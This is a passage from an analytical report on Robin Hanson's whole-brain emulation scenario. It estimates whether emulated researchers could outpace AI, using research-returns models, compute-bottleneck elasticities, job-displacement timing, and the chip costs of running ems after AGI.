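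The gap between 0.32 and 1.25 matters more than any particular number because it spans one. Below one, each improvement in ems adds fewer researchers than the next improvement requires, so progress slows unless someone builds more computers. Above one, software improvements alone keep speeding up research. The higher estimates look more relevant to AI than an average over the whole economy, but they come from a short period when computing power was growing very fast, and it is hard to tell how much of the progress the researchers caused.

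### AI that already does AI research

Companies can already see what happens when software does research, without waiting for ems, because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and computers.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. From past growth in research effort and in the efficiency of algorithms, they estimate that the two have risen at about the same rate. They also estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient improves a model's ability by about 0.065 points on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about

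1 / 6.5 = 15%

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Since then, surveyed engineers at Anthropic have said that a recent model makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% per point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain.

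A loop of that strength would still have a large effect. Each improvement would lead to another a bit more than half as large, so the total would be somewhat more than twice the original improvement. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the figure has probably been rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

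Ems would have an advantage over present AI systems, which still fail at some research tasks that people then have to do at human speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models progress as a mixture of two gains: more AI researchers for the same computing power, and fewer tasks that only humans can do. A good em could do every mental task that the original researcher could, so hardly any tasks would be left for humans. Ems could also produce as many expert demonstrations as AI developers wanted for training data, although they couldn't demonstrate abilities that no human has.

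But if today's loop soon becomes self-sustaining, other AGI will probably arrive long before cheap ems, and there will be no em era to measure. If ems come first, many AI agents that cost much less than a human will have worked on AI for decades without producing AGI. The most likely reasons would be that ideas had become much harder to find, or that progress required experiments the agents couldn't speed up. Either would also slow em researchers. So we can't apply the most optimistic current estimates of r to a world where ems arrived first, because those estimates would probably be wrong in that world.

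### Computers for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Adding many ems at once could finish the work quickly if extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by designing better ones. But if every new idea needs a large experiment, most of the ems would be waiting for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used a standard formula in which researchers L and research computing K combine into total effort F. With equal weights it is

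F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Imagine that the number of researchers rises a millionfold overnight while computing stays the same:

| σ | Total research effort rises | 150 years of research takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 150 years |
| 0.5 | Almost twofold | 75 years |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 8 weeks |
| 2.58 | 320,000-fold | 4 hours |

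Whitfill and Wu got the first and last of these values from the same data. As computing became cheaper compared with salaries, companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing good substitutes. But the models were also growing, and if a useful experiment has to be almost as large as the latest model, each experiment was becoming more expensive. Allowing for that gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

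Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. The fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests how uncertain the fraction is. It puts only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training.

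How much faster emulated researchers would finish depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict how large models will behave. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Researchers already make some such predictions, and Chan and colleagues think better ones are plausible. But some improvements seem to work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computing. If both are 100, ability is 10,000. If ems raised A to a million, ability would still be 10,000, but doubling the computing as well would raise it to 40,000.

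However, computing would also grow in an em economy. If ems and the computers for their experiments both doubled every month, total research effort would too, whatever the value of σ, and the 150 years of research would again take about ten months. Scarce experiments are therefore a much better argument against finishing overnight than against finishing within a year or two. They would remain a serious obstacle over a year or two only if experiments had to keep growing as fast as the models do, because extra computers would then allow larger experiments but not more of them. Ems and experiments would also need the same computers, so a company would at some point have to stop hiring ems, however good they were.

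Some delays would remain even with unlimited computers. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, and three months would be 250 subjective years for an em that thinks at a thousand times human speed. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding more efficient training methods, but nobody knows how much time either approach can save. If radically better AGI takes ten three-month training runs, each based on the results of the one before, it will take two and a half years however many ems are working on it.

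## Whether better AI would replace emulations suddenly, gradually or in advance

The em era would end on a particular date only if better AGI took over every job at once. So far this report has treated the knowledge gap as a single number, but software that beats ems at bookkeeping may still be far from beating them at plumbing. If each kind of work has its own gap, ems will lose their jobs one kind at a time.

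Hanson's survey of AI experts gives a rough idea of how much the gaps could differ. Suppose that ems become cheap a century after the survey, and that each field progresses at its old pace until then. After that, research effort in every field doubles monthly, as in the model above of a growing em economy.

| Field | Years of research left when ems become cheap | Months needed, proportional returns | Months needed, square-root returns |
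|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation | 80 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Analogical reasoning | 280 | 11.2 | 20.4 |
| Robotic grasping | over 1,880 | over 13.9 | over 25.9 |
| Explanations people can understand | over 3,880 | over 15.0 | over 28.0 |

The last field has almost fifty times as much research left as the first, but it finishes only about six months later, or eleven months with square-root returns. Reaching human level in a field is also easier than beating ems at a job, so the dates mean little and the pattern matters more. Ems could go from indispensable to mostly unemployed in half a year. A human would probably call that sudden, but an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience it as more than four centuries. If research effort doubled once a year instead, the same decline would take between five and six years.

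### Why old technologies survive

Hanson expects a gradual decline for a different reason, which he set out in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. *Our Future*, a collection of his posts on Arjun Panickssery's website, dates it to 9 July 2019. Some technologies almost eliminate their predecessors, as asphalt did by taking nearly all the traffic even though gravel still covers a lot of roads, but others never do. About half the world still lives outside cities, ten thousand years after people invented them, and people still walk, wear cotton and build with wood.

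Hanson's explanation is that an old technology survives if the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies. It can vary between uses, and also between versions of each technology. Here is a simple way to put numbers on this. Measure AI's cost advantage over ems on each task in factors of ten, and suppose that these advantages follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. Ems are then the cheaper choice on a share of tasks equal to

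Φ(−m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AI's average cost advantage | Tasks ems keep if it typically varies tenfold | Tasks ems keep if it typically varies twofold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 38% | 16% |
| 10 times | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Almost none |

Hanson argues that mental work covers a huge range of tasks and that people and computer systems both vary widely, so he expects something closer to the middle column. In that column, ems keep about a sixth of all tasks even when AI is ten times cheaper on average. They might earn more than a sixth of the income, because when AI makes some things very cheap, people can spend more on everything else.

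This is why Hanson thinks his scenario stays relevant even if ems earn only 10% of world income. That seems right for some of his predictions. Such ems would still compete with one another, and could train, copy themselves and retire much as he describes. But they wouldn't determine how fast the economy grows or who governs it, because other software would do far more of the work.

This argument also underlies Hanson's 80% confidence that his book will be a useful guide. His earlier figure depends on the edition. Alexander's *Book Review* quotes at least 10% from the 2016 hardback. Hanson's 2019 post and the paperback's preface, which he published in *Age of Em Paperback* in 2018, both quote the book's figure as at least 5%. He therefore seems to have halved the figure for the paperback and then raised it to 80% about a year later.

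An argument from variety can't easily justify such a large increase. Variety makes it more likely that ems will find work, which is one of the book's key assumptions. But both versions of the passage give a figure of at least 30% if those assumptions hold, so even complete certainty about them would only raise 5% to 30%. These were minimum figures, so Hanson may privately have been more confident. If he wasn't, he must also have come to trust the rest of his analysis much more, or begun to accept a looser match between the book and the future. The bets he offered are looser in one respect, since the period they cover starts only when ems are as cheap as the median human worker, and he can't lose if that never happens.

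### Which jobs ems could win back

People lose jobs to computers partly because computer chips keep improving while human brains stay much the same. This gives computers a similar advantage in every kind of work, so Hanson accepts that it might outweigh the differences between jobs and put people out of nearly all of them quickly. Ems would also benefit from better chips, which is why he expects them to win jobs back from software and then lose them again slowly.

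Whether ems could do this depends on what they cost when they arrive. Suppose a person charges $25 for an hour of bookkeeping and AI does the same work for $5. An em that costs $25 an hour won't get the job. If chips become five times cheaper, the em will cost $5, but the AI will cost $1. As long as computing makes up most of the cost of both, cheaper chips won't make the em cheaper than the AI. For that, the em's efficiency has to improve faster than the AI's.

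But if cell models are the last technology ems need, chips may be so cheap by the time those models arrive that the first ems cost $1 an hour. They would immediately replace a $5-an-hour AI at bookkeeping. Hanson's reversal is therefore possible, but only on tasks where AI needs more computing than a whole emulated brain or is very expensive to develop. He relies mainly on development costs, because he thinks brain software is so well integrated that, for a long time, matching it at what it does best would require unrealistically large investments.

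AI could have other advantages that apply to almost every job. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion thread about whether ems would be obsolete before they were possible, describes an employer who would like to create workers and switch them off at will, connect them directly to other computers, and owe them nothing. An em is a person with a claim to rights, so employers would prefer software that isn't a person, even if the two cost the same to run. Laws protecting ems would strengthen this preference. Without such laws, employers might treat ems almost like software, and AI's advantage would shrink.

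### One discovery or thousands

For ems to lose nearly all their work suddenly, AI would need to improve greatly on nearly every task at about the same time. A discovery that made AI a thousand times cheaper on every task would leave ems with about one task in 740, even if costs varied tenfold between tasks. Hanson thinks such discoveries are extremely rare. He calls the usual story, in which one team finds a few key insights and quickly builds a system that does almost all mental work better than anything else, "pretty crazy", though not impossible, because computer science has never produced an innovation anywhere near that size.

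*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that history is a poor guide to something unprecedented. In the comments, the author argues that a program able to plan its way to almost any goal could be quite simple, and asks why the path to the first such program should be long. Hanson objects that the author offers no other basis for estimating how fast AI will progress. He adds that critics can't use an AI's extreme intelligence to explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth, because it would become that intelligent only after that growth.

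Hanson has the stronger argument, at least about speed, because even a simple design can take a very long time to find. But if every AI company used the same general method and improved it a little each month, ems could lose all kinds of work at about the same time, even if no team had a secret or made a great discovery.

Since 2012, very large neural networks have replaced older methods in several fields, but this took many steps. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists twenty major deep-learning innovations from 1958 to 2022, and it leaves out many smaller improvements in areas such as training methods and data selection. Hanson observes that technologies that dominate strongly usually arrive in one large step. But neural networks suggest that a technology can spread almost as widely as asphalt while arriving gradually, so steady progress doesn't show that ems would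 keep their niches.

The same networks also provide some of the variety that Hanson's argument requires, since a general method can evidently be far better at some tasks than at others. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed the engineering but not the research, and AI has advanced much further in programming than in manual work.

The faster AI improves, the less time this unevenness would protect ems. In the bell-curve model with tenfold variation, the share of tasks that ems keep takes 8.5 years to fall from 90% to 10% if the cost of AI relative to ems halves every year, and about two and a half years if it falls tenfold every year. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a weakness can disappear quickly, although puzzles are much easier to practise on than most jobs.

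### Building ems after AGI

In most forecasts, non-em AGI arrives before ems. People might still build ems afterwards, with help from much better scientists, which raises the question of whether those ems could find work.

The memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates how long this would take if superintelligent AI did all the thinking. What remains is mostly waiting for chemistry and biology:

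| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Working out how neurons behave and change | 3–12 months |
| Testing an emulated mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

The first step is slow because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Even if simulations replaced most experiments, researchers would probably need one batch of neurons to find the rules and another to check them. Together, the steps would take 7 to 20 months, though they could overlap slightly. The memo's very optimistic case is about six months, assuming everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. The memo describes more than a year as more realistic, and its summary gives several years. A cautious team might also want to emulate a monkey before risking a person.

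A superintelligence might find a faster method, but the known alternatives aren't promising. X-rays can image brain tissue without slicing it, but so far only in pieces hundredths of a millimetre across, and imaging a human brain at present speeds would take millions of years. Researchers can also label neurons with DNA barcodes and read their connections by sequencing, but for a whole human brain they would have to infect all 86 billion neurons with viruses while the person was alive. According to the memo, not much effort went into thinking of what a superintelligence might invent instead, so six months is a guess about engineering rather than a physical limit.

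Computing would then limit how many ems could run. The memo takes forecasts of the world's supply of AI chips, counted in H100s, and assumes 20,000 chips for each em:

| End of year | AI chips in the world | Ems if they used every chip | Ems if they used 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

These counts would double if an em needed 10,000 chips and halve if it needed 40,000. Even if every AI chip in the world at the end of 2027 were used to run ems, there would be 5,000 of them, and each would have to earn about $2 billion a year for ems to make 10% of world income.

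They would also be slow by Hanson's standards. A simulation has to update every neuron ten thousand times per second of the em's experience, and all the chips must finish one update before they start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per update. At ten times, they have only 10, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. The memo therefore puts the limit at roughly five times human speed with current connections between chips. Hanson's typical em, at a thousand times human speed, would have a tenth of a microsecond per update. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so the em would need a much more compact computer built for the purpose.

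The shortage of chips could end, because an economy with superintelligent AI would presumably build many more. The cost of ems relative to AI is a bigger problem for Hanson. According to the memo, one copy of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for a single em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If a copy did as much work in an hour as the em, the em would need to become at least 1,250 times more efficient before it could win back any job from AI on cost. Cheaper chips would help both equally. The memo's forecast is that future AI models will need more chips, perhaps 100 or more per copy, but at 100 an em would still cost about 200 times as much.

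Hanson expects the first ems to run very inefficiently, so a gain of that size might be possible. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching the brain's abilities takes about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. At the speeds the memo assumes for brain simulation, an em that efficient would need only about 8 to 15 H100s, almost exactly as many as a copy of an AI model uses. Ems and AI would then compete on nearly equal terms, as Hanson imagines.

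But nobody knows how to make a particular person's mind run that cheaply. One possibility is distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the em. The memo's author thinks this could probably reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but doubts it would capture how their beliefs and memories develop over years. The smaller network would have to learn those changes from long runs of the original em, which would be slow and expensive. The author also expects purpose-built AI to stay ahead, because evolution had to build brains out of living cells and gave them many functions that office work doesn't need.

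If an em costs $40,000 an hour to run, Hanson's argument about ems winning jobs back fails for almost all ordinary work. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an em would need several hours at that rate. A customer who insisted on a human could hire a biological one for perhaps $200 an hour. That leaves ems with work that only a particular person can do, such as when a family business wants its dead founder's advice, and such work would make up far less than a tenth of the economy.

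Governments could change this by restricting AI. The memo's best case for ems is a worldwide moratorium on developing AI further, which would give people time to build ems and put copies of trusted individuals to work on making AI safe. If the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and ems take T months to build, it lasts long enough with probability

e^(−hT)

With T at 12 months and h at one in twelve, e^(−hT) is 37%. Emulation research done before AGI could improve the odds a little. If it saves Δ months, the chance that the saving makes the difference is about hΔ·e^(−hT), which is never more than Δ/(eT). The memo estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would save about 0.3 months, which adds less than one percentage point. It gives only a 1% chance that both ems would help and governments would agree to a moratorium.

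A moratorium on improving AI wouldn't necessarily give ems many ordinary jobs. Companies could keep using the AI they already had, which would still be far cheaper than an em. Ems would do most paid work only if governments also banned the use of advanced AI and ems became cheaper than people.

### A hedge against a stall

AI progress might also stop short of AGI even without a ban. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) argues that this possibility makes emulation worth working on now. Koene starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected AI either to reach AGI within about a decade or to slow down sharply.

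Aschenbrenner measured progress in tenfold increases in effective computing, which combines spending, better chips and more efficient algorithms. He expected about five in four years and more than ten over the decade. Ordinary chip improvements had never given more than about one and a half per decade. But much of the increase can happen only once. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending $100 billion or even $1 trillion on computing clusters, but they can't easily go much further. They can redesign chips specifically for AI only once, and they will eventually have hired most of the talented researchers.

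If all this fails to produce AGI, Koene argues, it will be cheaper to hire human researchers than to build larger models. Progress will then depend on new ideas, which may have to come from studying the brain. He prefers whole-brain emulation to studying single regions because he thinks intelligence depends on how the brain's different methods work together. For example, one part of the brain may store a new memory after a single experience while another recognises what the eyes see, and enlarging either part would not enable it to do the other's job. With a model copied from a brain's circuits, researchers could follow a thought from beginning to end and see which circuits caused it.

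Koene thought it would become clear within a few years whether scaling had stalled. Two years later, AI was still improving quickly, so the case for the hedge depends on a stall that hasn't happened. The hedge could still be worth paying for, since Schons's estimate of $100 million for an accurate fly-sized brain model is far less than companies spend on AI. But a hedge of that size would provide only an early start. Even on Schons's optimistic dates, a human emulation is more than twenty years away, so most of the work would come after everyone knew about the stall.

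A long stall would suit Hanson's scenario well, because ems wouldn't have to win jobs back from AI. They would only have to cost less than people in the jobs AI still couldn't do. Suppose people still earned 40% of world income from such jobs, and ems then did the same amount of work for a quarter of the price. Ems would earn about a seventh of world income, more than the 10% Hanson asks for.

But Koene wants emulation research partly so that AI developers can learn from it. If they find the ideas he hopes for by studying the first emulated animals, they could end the stall themselves, perhaps decades before anyone can afford to employ a human em.
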